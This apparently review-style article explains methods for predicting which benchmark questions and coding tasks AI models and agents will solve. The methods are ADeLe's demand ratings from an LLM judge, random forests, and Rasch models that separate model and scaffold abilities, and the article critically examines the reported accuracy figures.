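Each of the 18 scales has a rubric, a written guide that defines the scale, describes each level from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. Level 0 means the question makes no demand of that kind. For the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate study and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues wanted a 4 in logic to be comparable to a 4 in chemistry, so they used the same rule of thumb for every scale: about one person in 10^(level − 1) can answer a question at a given level. By this rule, about one person in a hundred can answer a level 3 question, and one in ten thousand can answer a level 5 question. The rule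 guided the writing of the rubrics, but nobody has tested it on a sample of ten thousand people.

GPT-4o served as the judge and rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales, for a total of 289,944 ratings. For each rating, it received one rubric and one question, with instructions to reason step by step and finish with a whole number from 0 to 5. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, most of them from the 2024 proceedings of major AI conferences. They include olympiad mathematics, chemistry, medical calculations, civil-service examinations and puzzles about dates.

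The prompt includes neither a target nor a request for a score, so leakage is less of a concern than it was for Park and colleagues. There is no obvious way for a remembered benchmark result to influence a rating of how much spatial reasoning a question needs.

The scales overlap. Ratings for learning and abstraction correlate above 0.8 with two other scales, and six well-chosen scales predict success nearly as well as all 19 numbers. Anyone who only wants a prediction could therefore use far fewer rubrics. The full set is more useful for explaining failures, for example by showing that a target model lacks knowledge of the natural sciences rather than skill in logic.

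### Atypicality, volume and unguessability

Three of the numbers describe features that make a question harder or easier without changing what the target needs to know or understand.

Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared on the internet, in textbooks or in tests, so it is a rough guide to contamination. If the assessor had only the reasoning rating, success on famous puzzles would make the target look better at reasoning than it is. The judge can only estimate atypicality from the question's text, because it has no access to the target's training data.

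Volume is proportional to the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need to read and complete the task. Zhou and colleagues illustrate it with an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. The exercise requires no more mathematical skill than a single addition, but each addition is another chance to make an error, as is each step in a longer task. Benchmark designers often make questions harder by bundling easy parts together, and a rating for quantitative reasoning alone would not reflect the added difficulty.

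Unguessability is 100 minus the percentage chance of getting the answer by luck. A question with four options scores 75, one with ten options scores 90, and a good open question scores close to 100. Unguessability matters most when a question is far beyond the target's abilities, because the target might still succeed a quarter of the time with four options, but almost never without them.

All three help prediction because benchmark designers use them to adjust difficulty. Zhou and colleagues expect them to account for an important part of what is predictable about a model's success. But atypicality and volume correlate strongly with many of the other ratings, so their separate contribution is hard to isolate. In these benchmarks, long and unusual questions also tend to require more knowledge and reasoning.

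### How far people agree with the ratings

To check the judge, Zhou and colleagues drew 50 questions for each scale, 900 in all, with at least three at every level. Five of them served as raters, and three independently rated each question. When the highest and lowest ratings for a question were two or more levels apart, the raters discussed it until they agreed. They decided the other questions by majority vote.

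The measure of agreement was an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would produce. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they might as well have rated at random, and researchers usually regard 0.7 as good. Before the meeting, the human raters averaged 0.83, with the lowest agreement on social-science knowledge, at 0.70. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human consensus averaged 0.86 and ranged from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94 for natural sciences and verbal expression. (In one place the preprint describes these figures as rank correlations, but its table and methods section give them as r_WG.)

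An average of 0.86 could still mean that GPT-4o's ratings are quite often one level away from the human consensus. Under the standard formula for a six-level scale, two raters who differ by exactly one level on every question score 0.83. On these scales, one level is supposed to separate a question that one person in a hundred can answer from one that only one in a thousand can.

Using raters who wrote the rubrics also favours agreement, because they know what they meant. People who had only the text might agree less, both with one another and with the judge. Zhou and colleagues do not treat the human ratings as the truth, and they regard successful prediction as another necessary test of the scales. A judge that consistently rated one level too high on some scale would agree less with people, but its ratings could still give equally accurate predictions, because the assessor learns from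 those ratings what each level means for the target model.

### From ratings to an ability profile

The target then attempts all the questions, and its results are used to calculate its ability on each of the 18 scales. For example, to measure the natural-science knowledge of Llama-3.1-405B, Meta's largest Llama model in the study, Zhou and colleagues first set aside every question that has a higher rating on some other scale, because a failure on such a question might have little to do with science. This leaves about 3,800 of the 16,108 questions. They then calculate the share that the model answers correctly at each level of science knowledge and fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B.

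Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of those 3,800 questions correctly. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would stay the same. Its ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. But in the Rasch model, abilities and difficulties come from the same table of results, so adding new models can change both.

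The ability is stable when the number of questions at each level changes, but not when the questions themselves change. If another benchmark's level 4 science questions are harder for reasons that the 18 scales miss, the same model will appear less able on them. Abilities above 5 are particularly uncertain because no question has a rating above 5. They depend on the assumed shape of the curve and on an artificial data point that sets the success rate to zero at level 20. That point carries half of the total weight in the fit.

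The profiles show plausible differences between models. Larger models score higher on the knowledge scales, and these scores depend mainly on size. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are stronger at logical and quantitative reasoning. They also do better at identifying relevant information and at modelling other minds, although only about 300 questions in the battery test the latter.

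### One question from rating to probability

One of the examples that Zhou and colleagues give is a syllogism with four premises: every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. The target has to say what follows about A and E. (Nothing does, which is part of the difficulty.)

Using one rubric at a time, the judge might give the question a 4 for logical reasoning, a 0 for modelling other minds, a 3 for learning and abstraction, a 2 for both formal-science knowledge and volume, and at most a 2 on each of the other rubrics. The question is open, so its unguessability is close to 100. Together, these scores describe the question as a list of 19 numbers.

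A reader can compare this list with the target's profile. If the target's ability in logical reasoning is 3.2, below the 4 that the question demands, the target will probably fail even if it scores high on chemistry knowledge. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a target has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the target will fail because it is two levels short on the second scale. A method that compared averages would predict success, because the target's average ability is higher than the question's average demand.

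Comparing a question's demands with the target's ability profile gives an explanation and a rough forecast. A random forest, trained to give more accurate probabilities, doesn't use the ability profile. It learns directly from the 19 numbers for each question in the battery and whether the target answered that question correctly.

Each tree in the forest sorts questions with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the rating for logic is above 3 and whether unguessability is above 80. The syllogism ends up in a group with similar training questions. If the target solved 12 of the 40 questions in that group, the tree's estimate is 30%. Other trees use different tests and may give 20% or 45%. The forecast is the average over all the trees. Rewriting the syllogism as a multiple-choice question with four options would lower its unguessability to 75. Some trees would then group it with questions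 that the target can sometimes guess, and the forecast would probably rise.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate forest for each of 15 target models. The weakest, OpenAI's early model Babbage-002, solved 10% of the battery, and the strongest, OpenAI's o1, solved 84%. The researchers compared the forests with two assessors that worked from the text of the questions. One was a random forest that used the average of the GloVe embeddings of a question's words (GloVe is an older method that assigns each word a fixed list of numbers). The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model fine-tuned to predict success.

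The researchers tested all three in three ways. They held out individual questions from tasks used in training, entire tasks, or entire benchmarks. The table gives averages over the 15 targets, weighted by each target's accuracy so that stronger models count for more. Calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points.

| Held out | Ratings: AUROC | Ratings: ECE | Embeddings: AUROC | Embeddings: ECE | Fine-tuned Llama: AUROC | Fine-tuned Llama: ECE |
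|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.84 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 3.2 | 0.84 | 4.3 |
| Tasks | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 4.7 | 0.79 | 7.5 |
| Benchmarks | 0.75 | 3.7 | 0.48 | 11.4 | 0.69 | 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on the ratings order questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama's predictions do, but their probabilities are better calibrated. Once the judge had produced the ratings, training a forest on them took four seconds per target, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on one graphics processor.

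The ratings gain an advantage as the questions become less familiar. On held-out benchmarks, their AUROC is 0.055 higher than the fine-tuned Llama's, and their calibration error is less than a third as large. This is good evidence that the ratings carry over to new benchmarks better than the wording of the questions does. The evidence that they beat the best possible text-based predictor is weaker, because GloVe was a dated choice and Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned only one fairly small model.

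On held-out benchmarks, the embedding assessor had an AUROC of 0.40 for GPT-4o. This means that when it compared a question GPT-4o got right with one it got wrong, it more often gave the higher probability of success to the one it got wrong. Misleading topic cues, as in the chemistry example, are one likely cause. Another possible cause is pooling, if the researchers combined the predictions for all the benchmarks before calculating the AUROC. Holding out an easy benchmark leaves training data that are harder than average, so an assessor that can't tell how hard the new questions are will give them low probabilities, and it will give high ones when a hard benchmark is held out. In the pooled predictions, easy questions would then tend to rank below hard ones, and an assessor with no information would score below 0.5. The same effect would slightly lower the scores of the other two assessors.

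Each AUROC covers questions from many benchmarks at once. Part of the 0.84 must come from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones, as in Krsteski and Meyer's data. The AUROC within a single benchmark, which matters to a team with a draft benchmark, could therefore be much lower.

Second, a small calibration error over all the benchmarks does not guarantee an accurate predicted score for any one benchmark. Suppose a forest predicts a 60% chance of success on every question in two held-out benchmarks, and the target scores 75% on one and 45% on the other. If the benchmarks are the same size, the pooled calibration error is zero, yet each predicted score is wrong by 15 points. The 3.7 points in the table may hide such errors. The team would learn more from the average error in the predicted score for each held-out benchmark.

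### Why reasoning models are harder to predict

Moving to unfamiliar benchmarks affects some targets much more than others. The next table gives the AUROC of the ratings-based forests for six of them. The two Qwen models are small ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

| Target | Battery solved | Held-out questions | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
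| GPT-4o | 71% | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 77% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| R1-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 70% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 56% | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B lose 0.05 to 0.06 between the first test and the last. The four reasoning models lose 0.13 to 0.14, mostly in the step from held-out tasks to held-out benchmarks.

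GPT-4o was both the judge and the most predictable target. It was also the easiest model for the fine-tuned Llama to predict, even though Llama never saw the ratings, so GPT-4o's predictability may not be due to a judge's ratings fitting its own mistakes best.

Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations for the losses, the first of which is thin coverage. Twenty benchmarks cannot contain every combination of demands, and some, such as the chemistry benchmark ChemLLMBench, have combinations that the others lack. When the researchers hold out such a benchmark, the forest has no similar questions to train on. Most of the benchmarks also require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other minds. The researchers expect that a set of benchmarks with better coverage would raise prediction accuracy on new benchmarks to the level they found on familiar ones.

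Their second explanation is a shortage of very hard questions. The best models solve many of the questions at level 5, the top of the scale, so the forest has few failures to train on and cannot learn where the models' limits are. The weakest models have the opposite problem, because the battery contains few questions easy enough for them.

Both shortages are real, but they don't fully account for the table. R1-Qwen-14B solved about as much of the battery as Llama-3.1-405B, so the forest had about as many failures to learn from, but AUROC fell by 0.14 for R1-Qwen-14B and only 0.05 for Llama-3.1-405B. R1-Qwen-7B failed 44% of the questions, and its AUROC fell as much as o1's. A shortage of hard questions might explain the result for o1, but it can hardly explain the results for the two R1-Qwen models. Thin coverage doesn't fully explain the results either, because all the targets attempted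 the same questions, so the forest's training data had the same gaps for each of them. Thin coverage would have to hurt predictions more for reasoning models than for the others.

A reasoning model's success may depend on things that vary between benchmarks and that the 19 numbers don't measure, such as whether the model can check its own answer or whether it reaches its length limit before it finishes. The small reasoning models are also strong in logic but limited in knowledge, so a random forest may need more examples to learn how the two combine.

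Several tests could separate these explanations, and some of them need only the existing results:

- Remove the questions that GPT-4o found hardest until it solves 84% of the remainder, as o1 does on the full battery, and train its forest again. If the AUROC on held-out benchmarks falls to about 0.71, a shortage of failures is enough to explain o1's result.
- Train the forests on five benchmarks, then ten, then fifteen, and test them on the same held-out ones each time. If coverage is the problem, accuracy should still be rising at fifteen, and it should rise faster for reasoning models.
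- Compare held-out benchmarks whose combinations of demands also occur in the training data with those whose combinations do not. The losses should be concentrated in the second group.
- Run one model with its chain of thought switched on and then off. This would show whether reasoning itself makes a target harder to predict, because everything else about the model would stay the same.

New questions would test the second explanation most directly. Zhou and colleagues propose a further rubric that would split the current 5+ category into levels from 5 to 10+, with harder questions to fill them. Such questions will be needed more as models improve, because if a target model solved 95% of the current battery, its forest would have only about 800 failures to learn from, spread over 20 benchmarks.

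### Why a new target still has to take the test

The judge's ratings describe only the question, so the judge rates each question once and the same 19 numbers apply to both Babbage-002 and o1. If a team has a hundred draft questions and a target that has already been through the battery, it needs only 1,800 ratings to predict the target's results, without running the target on any of the drafts.

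A newly released target has no forest or ability profile, so someone must first run it on the battery and grade its answers. Zhou and colleagues offer a smaller battery that omits most of the redundant questions and produces nearly the same profiles. Even with this version, the target has to answer thousands of questions before anyone can predict its results on a hundred new ones. This is worthwhile if many teams will want forecasts about the model, but not if the only goal is to predict its results on one small benchmark, which would cost less to run directly.

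Testing the target directly also lets ADeLe use a judge that is older than the target, as long as the judge can still rate the questions correctly. Park and colleagues needed a judge whose training data included information about the target.

A forest trained on one target's results applies only to that target, so it cannot predict how a future model will do. An ability profile is easier to project forward because it places successive models on the same 18 scales. A forecaster could extend the trend on each scale and compare the projected abilities with the demands of a new benchmark. However, the projected abilities of strong models would soon pass level 5, and the current questions can't show what a model with an ability of 7 can do.

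The battery also consists mainly of questions with short factual answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it contains few tasks in which a model must interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions as it goes. To fix a bug, for example, an agent has to find the right file, edit it, run the tests and recover from its mistakes. Its success depends on the scaffold as well as the model, but none of the 18 scales describes a scaffold or the state of a code repository.

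## Predicting which coding tasks agents will solve

To predict results on coding tasks, Ge and colleagues show the judge each task's repository, tests and reference solution as well as its wording. Their data are public records of which agents solved which tasks on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO. SWE-bench Pro has harder bug fixes than SWE-bench Verified, from a wider range of projects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks on the command line. In GSO, an agent has to speed up a program to at least 95% of the speed of an expert's version without breaking it.

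### Difficulty from the text of a question

The method extends earlier work on exam-style questions. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025), Truong, Tu and colleagues predicted how hard a new question was from its text, without running many models on it. They used 172 models' answers to 217,268 questions from 22 datasets. They put a short description of the dataset in front of each question, passed the text through the language model Llama-3-8B and took its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A linear formula turned those numbers into a difficulty. The predicted difficulties fitted the models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated directly from the answers.

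Truong and colleagues fitted one formula for each dataset and another for all 22 together. They tested both on questions from the same datasets, so their experiment does not show how well the formula would work on a new benchmark. They suggest that a question may be hard for a model if its training data contained little similar text, but they leave this for others to test.

Unlike an exam question, a bug report leaves out much of what the model has to work with. One report may require a one-line change and another, equally clear, a rewrite of several files. The fix also has to pass tests that the agent may never see.

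### Fitting difficulties, then learning to predict them

In the first of two stages, Ge and colleagues fit the Rasch model to the table of which agents solved which tasks. If every agent has attempted every task, a task's fitted difficulty depends only on how many agents solved it.

In the second stage they keep these difficulties fixed and look for a formula that reproduces them from a numerical description of each task:

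predicted difficulty = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is a feature of the task, such as a rating of how complex the solution is, and each w is that feature's weight. Ridge regression sets the weights by minimizing the prediction errors plus a penalty for large weights. Without the penalty, a formula with thousands of features could match the difficulties of a few hundred tasks perfectly and still predict the difficulty of a new task badly.

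Suppose the formula uses these invented weights. It starts at −1.5, adds 0.5 for each point of solution complexity and 0.3 for each point of codebase scope, and subtracts 0.4 for each point of "the description hints at the solution". A task rated 4, 3 and 1 on these features has a difficulty of 1.0, and an agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of solving it. If someone rewrote the description to spell out the fix, raising the hint rating to 3, the difficulty would fall to 0.2 and the agent's chance would rise to 86%.

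Truong and colleagues fitted abilities and weights together in one step. Ge and colleagues report that two stages work better, but the choice seems to matter little, since their AUROCs for the two versions differ by less than 0.03 and each version is sometimes ahead.

The features come from two sources. One is an embedding, as before, except that the text now includes the reference solution and ends with a question about how difficult the task is for a coding agent. The other is a set of 15 ratings, most of them on a scale from 1 to 5:

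| What the rating describes | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Problem statement (10) | Hints at the solution; specialised knowledge; logical reasoning; unusualness; difficulty of checking a fix; precision of the error report; difficulty of debugging; how much of the code matters; whether similar problems are common; risk of side effects |
| Tests (1) | Coverage of unusual cases |
| Reference solution (1) | Complexity of the change |
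| Repository (3) | Size; how concentrated the fix is; complexity of the programming language |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gives the first twelve ratings after reading the statement, tests and solution together. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gives the three repository ratings after exploring the files as an agent, using about 8 to 15 commands and without attempting the task.

The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 names the benchmark and, on SWE-bench, includes the task's identifier. Public results for that task may have been in the judge's training data and could influence its ratings. Ge and colleagues report no check for this.

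### New tasks from a familiar benchmark

For the first test, Ge and colleagues divided each benchmark's tasks at random into five groups and predicted the results on each group from the other four. They repeated this with 20 different divisions. The baseline uses each agent's average success rate on the training tasks as its prediction, and the oracle is a Rasch model fitted to all the results. The table shows AUROC, and its last row gives the share of the gap between baseline and oracle that the combined features close.

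| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Judge's ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| Oracle | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |
| Share of possible gain | 54% | 41% | 35% | 30% |

The baseline scores above 0.5 only because the data combine results from strong and weak agents. A predictor can beat it only by distinguishing between tasks within the same benchmark, so this test is stricter than the pooled tests by Krsteski and Meyer and by Zhou and colleagues.

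On SWE-bench Verified, the features achieve about half the possible gain, which is good for a method that runs no agent on the new tasks. On the other three benchmarks, they achieve about a third. Dividing the tasks at random makes the test somewhat easier than it looks, because bug fixes from the same project end up in both the training and test groups. If one project's code is harder for agents than another's, an embedding of the task's text can help predict success by revealing which project the task comes from.

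Fifteen ratings did better than the embeddings on three of the four benchmarks. Adding the embeddings to the ratings raised AUROC by 0.020 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.009 on GSO, and made almost no difference on the other two.

The choice of judge mattered little except on GSO. Replacing Claude Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the combined result by at most 0.02 on the other three benchmarks. On GSO, the result fell from 0.804 to 0.746 with Sonnet and to 0.701 with GPT-5.4, and the GPT-5.4 result is worse than the baseline. (The 0.804 differs from the table because these figures come from a separate run.) Since Ge and colleagues chose Opus after seeing such comparisons, their GSO results are probably a little better than another team should expect.

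### What the judge gains from seeing the solution

Some forecasters have only a description of the task. To find out how much this hurts their predictions, Ge and colleagues first showed the judge only the problem statement, then added the repository, the tests and the solution in turn. At each step, the judge again rated the tasks for which its prompt had changed, and the researchers used the 15 ratings with the largest weights.

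| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| … and repository | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| … and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| … and solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

More information never made the predictions worse. In Ge and colleagues' figures, the solution brings the largest gain only on GSO, although they write that it does so on three of the four benchmarks. The tests help most on SWE-bench Verified, and the repository helps most on SWE-bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, predictions from the problem statement alone are nearly as good as those from all the information together. This may be partly because the judge's prompt for that benchmark includes its makers' rating of each task as easy,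 medium or hard.

On GSO, a judge that doesn't see the solution barely beats the baseline, and one that sees only the statement does slightly worse than the baseline. The statement contains little more than which function should run faster. The solution shows whether storing earlier results is enough or whether the expert had to rewrite the function in a lower-level language. It also sets the pass mark, because the agent has to come within 5% of the expert's speed. The task is therefore harder when the expert made a larger improvement, and a judge can't tell from the statement how large it was.

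The results with embeddings were similar. Embedding only the problem statement, as in the original method of Truong and colleagues, gave an AUROC of 0.755 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.695 on GSO. Adding the solution raised these to 0.824 and 0.756, but slightly lowered the AUROC on Terminal-Bench, from 0.776 to 0.767.

Whether a forecaster has a solution depends on where the tasks come from. A team that builds a benchmark from bugs programmers have already fixed has the fix and the tests for every task, but someone forecasting when agents will solve an open research problem, or build a product that does not exist yet, has neither. The second and third rows of the table apply to such tasks, and in those rows the judge's lead over the baseline ranges from 0 to 0.08.

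These comparisons do not show why the extra material helps. A complex solution may make a task hard, or it may only reveal a difficulty that a more careful reader could have found in the task statement. Ge and colleagues lean towards the first explanation and propose testing it with altered tasks that differ in only one respect, such as the same bug with stricter tests.

### Separate abilities for the model and the scaffold

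The work described so far makes predictions within a single benchmark. To predict results on a new benchmark, a forecaster needs agents' abilities measured on other benchmarks, on a scale that several leaderboards share. But few agents appear on more than one leaderboard. If SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench have no agent in common, their ability scales have separate, arbitrary zero points, so the results cannot show which benchmark is harder.

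Models and scaffolds recur across leaderboards far more often than particular pairings do. Ge and colleagues therefore split an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β)

Suppose a model ran in one scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and in another on Terminal-Bench. Its own ability has to be the same on both benchmarks, and the results of other models in those scaffolds show how much each scaffold adds. Enough of these overlaps put all four benchmarks on one scale.

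On that scale, model abilities run from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Scaffolds differ much less, with nearly all between −1.2 and 1.5. Anthropic's Claude Code has a surprisingly low −0.7, but the data support it, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better on Terminal-Bench in at least four other scaffolds. Many of the other scaffold abilities are unreliable because 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear only once, so each of their estimates reflects whatever was unusual about a single agent.

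Ge and colleagues tested the split on agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared in the training data, but never together. The baseline uses each task's average success rate as its prediction.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model and scaffold abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Oracle | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The split covers more than four fifths of the possible gain on both benchmarks. This is much easier than predicting performance on new tasks, because other agents' results had already shown how hard every task was.

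The test is weaker evidence on whether the two abilities combine by addition. Ge and colleagues compared the sum with seven other ways of combining them on SWE-bench Verified, and six came within 0.006 AUROC of it. Using only the larger ability gave 0.937, compared with 0.939 for the sum. Task difficulties and large differences between models determine most of the comparisons that make up an AUROC, so even a wrong rule for scaffolds lowers it very little.

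They also fitted model abilities to Terminal-Bench results from a single scaffold, Terminus 2. These abilities had a correlation of 0.974 with those fitted to the full Terminal-Bench data. But each model had run in only about three scaffolds on average, including Terminus 2, so the two sets of abilities were partly fitted to the same results.

The method cannot handle unseen models or scaffolds, and it excludes agents that combine several models or do not disclose which model they use. For new models, Truong and colleagues tried estimating ability from training compute, using a formula fitted to the 67 models for which they could find that figure. The AUROC was 0.82 when both the models and the questions were new. However, the developers of many leading models do not disclose training compute, and it cannot be used to estimate the effect of the scaffold.

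### A benchmark that no agent has attempted

Ge and colleagues next fitted their whole method on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The fourth was either SWE-bench Pro or GSO, where every model ran in the same scaffold. The baseline here is each model's success rate on the other three benchmarks, regardless of scaffold.

| Predictor | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.571 | 0.637 |
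| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Judge's ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Oracle | 0.913 | 0.912 |

The judge's ratings achieve 37% of the possible gain on SWE-bench Pro and 39% on GSO. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate, which a team can refine after running some agents.

Adding embeddings to the ratings helped or did no harm within a benchmark, but here it lowered AUROC by 0.022 on one benchmark and 0.024 on the other. These drops are consistent but small, and the two predictors' uncertainty ranges overlap. They also fit Zhou and colleagues' ADeLe results, in which embeddings lost far more accuracy than ratings on unfamiliar benchmarks. In these coding tasks, the text cue that misleads the predictor may be a particular project or style of bug report.

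The baseline is weak because a model's average success rate depends on which benchmarks it was tested on. A model tested only on Terminal-Bench looks worse than an equally able one tested only on SWE-bench Verified. The joint Rasch model corrects for this even without the judge. A baseline that used the same abilities but gave every task the same difficulty would isolate the judge's contribution, but Ge and colleagues do not report one.

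The within-benchmark baselines give an idea of how much this could matter. They rank agents by their actual success on the benchmark in question and reach 0.656 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.718 on GSO. If the joint abilities ranked the agents equally well, the judge's ratings would add only 0.040 and 0.025, or 16% and 13% of the distance to the oracle. The truth probably lies somewhere between these figures and the 37% and 39% above. (The comparison is rough, since the two tests do not include exactly the same agents.)

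The researchers also already had some knowledge of the two benchmarks. They had picked 15 of the 28 ratings by hand for their usefulness across benchmarks, and chosen the judge after comparing its results on all four benchmarks. A team with a draft benchmark would have to use the ratings and judge as they are.

Finally, the test does not show whether the method can predict a score, because the AUROC would be the same if the method rated every task in the new benchmark two logits too easy.

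The difficulties that Ge and colleagues fitted to all the results show how much such an error could matter. Excluding tasks that no agent solved, the average difficulty is −0.87 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 on SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 on GSO. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.01. In a scaffold with an ability of zero, it would solve a task of average difficulty 95% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 83% on SWE-bench Pro and 29% on GSO. A predictor that ranked GSO's tasks correctly but gave them the average difficulty of SWE-bench Pro would forecast 83% for an average GSO task instead of 29%. The judge may well rate GSO's tasks as harder, since they call for more specialised knowledge, but an AUROC cannot confirm that it does.

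### When the scaffold changes

Later work casts doubt on two implications of simply adding model and scaffold abilities: that the best model in one scaffold is the best in every other, and that a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success equally on every task. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) extended the Rasch model with terms for particular combinations, such as a model that suits a scaffold or a scaffold that suits a task. They fitted it to 29,923 runs from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which covers nine benchmarks, 54 models and 13 scaffolds.

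They measured how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The estimates ranged from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, to 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark Online-Mind2Web. They also estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. A single number per scaffold cannot represent these differences, because two scaffolds might solve different tasks and still have about the same overall score.

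These estimates are imprecise because most of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the rest had three. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range is almost 0 to 0.58. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment. Changing only the scaffold changed one model's average reward by up to 0.267, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold but came last of three models in another. With 15 runs per combination, those differences were not statistically significant.

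Ge and colleagues expect the problem to grow as developers train models together with scaffolds built for them. Letting some models respond more strongly to scaffolds than others did not improve AUROC on their data, but AUROC is too insensitive for this to be strong evidence.

Rankings of complete agents are much more stable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) covers 33 scaffolds across seven HAL benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0. A new agent attempts some of a benchmark's tasks, and a regression fitted to earlier agents, rather than a judge, estimates its score on the whole benchmark. Ndzomga varied which agents were left out when fitting the regression. R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score and negative for worse ones.

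| Agents kept out of the fit | R² of predicted scores | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agents submitted later | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| All agents with one scaffold | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.54 | 0.90 |

The table shows results for the best task-selection method on each benchmark, and averages over all methods fall similarly. With an unfamiliar scaffold, the predicted scores became much less accurate, but the order of the agents hardly changed. On Online-Mind2Web, R² was negative even though the rank correlation stayed above 0.90.

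Unfamiliar scaffolds cannot fully explain the drop in R², because R² fell furthest when the agents left out were chosen at random. The seven HAL benchmarks have only 13 to 38 agents each, so a random fifth is three to eight agents, and R² is erratic with so few. Each of these benchmarks also has only two scaffolds, so leaving one out removes a large share of the training data. Some of the drop may therefore come from having fewer agents to learn from.

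The stable rankings are consistent with the findings of Hardy and colleagues, who also found that benchmarks rank complete agents reliably, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Reliabilities were lower, at 0.15 to 0.84, for ranking the models themselves regardless of scaffold. In Ndzomga's experiment, each agent had already attempted part of the benchmark in its own scaffold, so its results included the scaffold's effect. A forecaster who uses a model's results in one scaffold to predict its results in another cannot assume that the models will rank in the same order.

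Ndzomga also found that the best tasks for ranking new agents were those that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. Running only those reduced the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The experiment used actual success rates, but picking out such tasks requires only a rough idea of difficulty, so a judge might be able to do it for a draft benchmark before anyone has run an agent.

### Errors in what counts as solved

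Ge and colleagues' method treats each task as either solved or unsolved. Partial credit would need a different statistical model, and combining repeated attempts into one result loses information. Agents attempted each Terminal-Bench task several times, and the main analysis counts a task as solved if at least half the attempts succeeded. This makes agents look more consistent than they are. For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed in a majority of five attempts 68% of the time. Treating every attempt as a separate result led to the same conclusions.

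Faulty tests are a more serious problem because they affect both the difficulties the judge learns from and the results it has to predict. Some tests check for behaviour that the problem statement never mentions, so sensible fixes fail. Others let incomplete fixes pass. According to work by Zhu and colleagues that Ndzomga cites, seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill, or graders that accepted wrong answers.

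A judge that reads the tests may learn to detect such faults. If a test requires an error message that the statement never specifies, the judge can infer that agents will probably fail. That improves the AUROC and helps a team that wants to predict scores on the benchmark as it stands. But the judge would then rate a task as difficult when it is only unfair, and this could account for part of the improvement it gets from seeing the tests on SWE-bench Verified. A team could check by having programmers repair a sample of faulty tests, rerunning the agents' fixes against them, and seeing whether the judge's predictions get better or worse.

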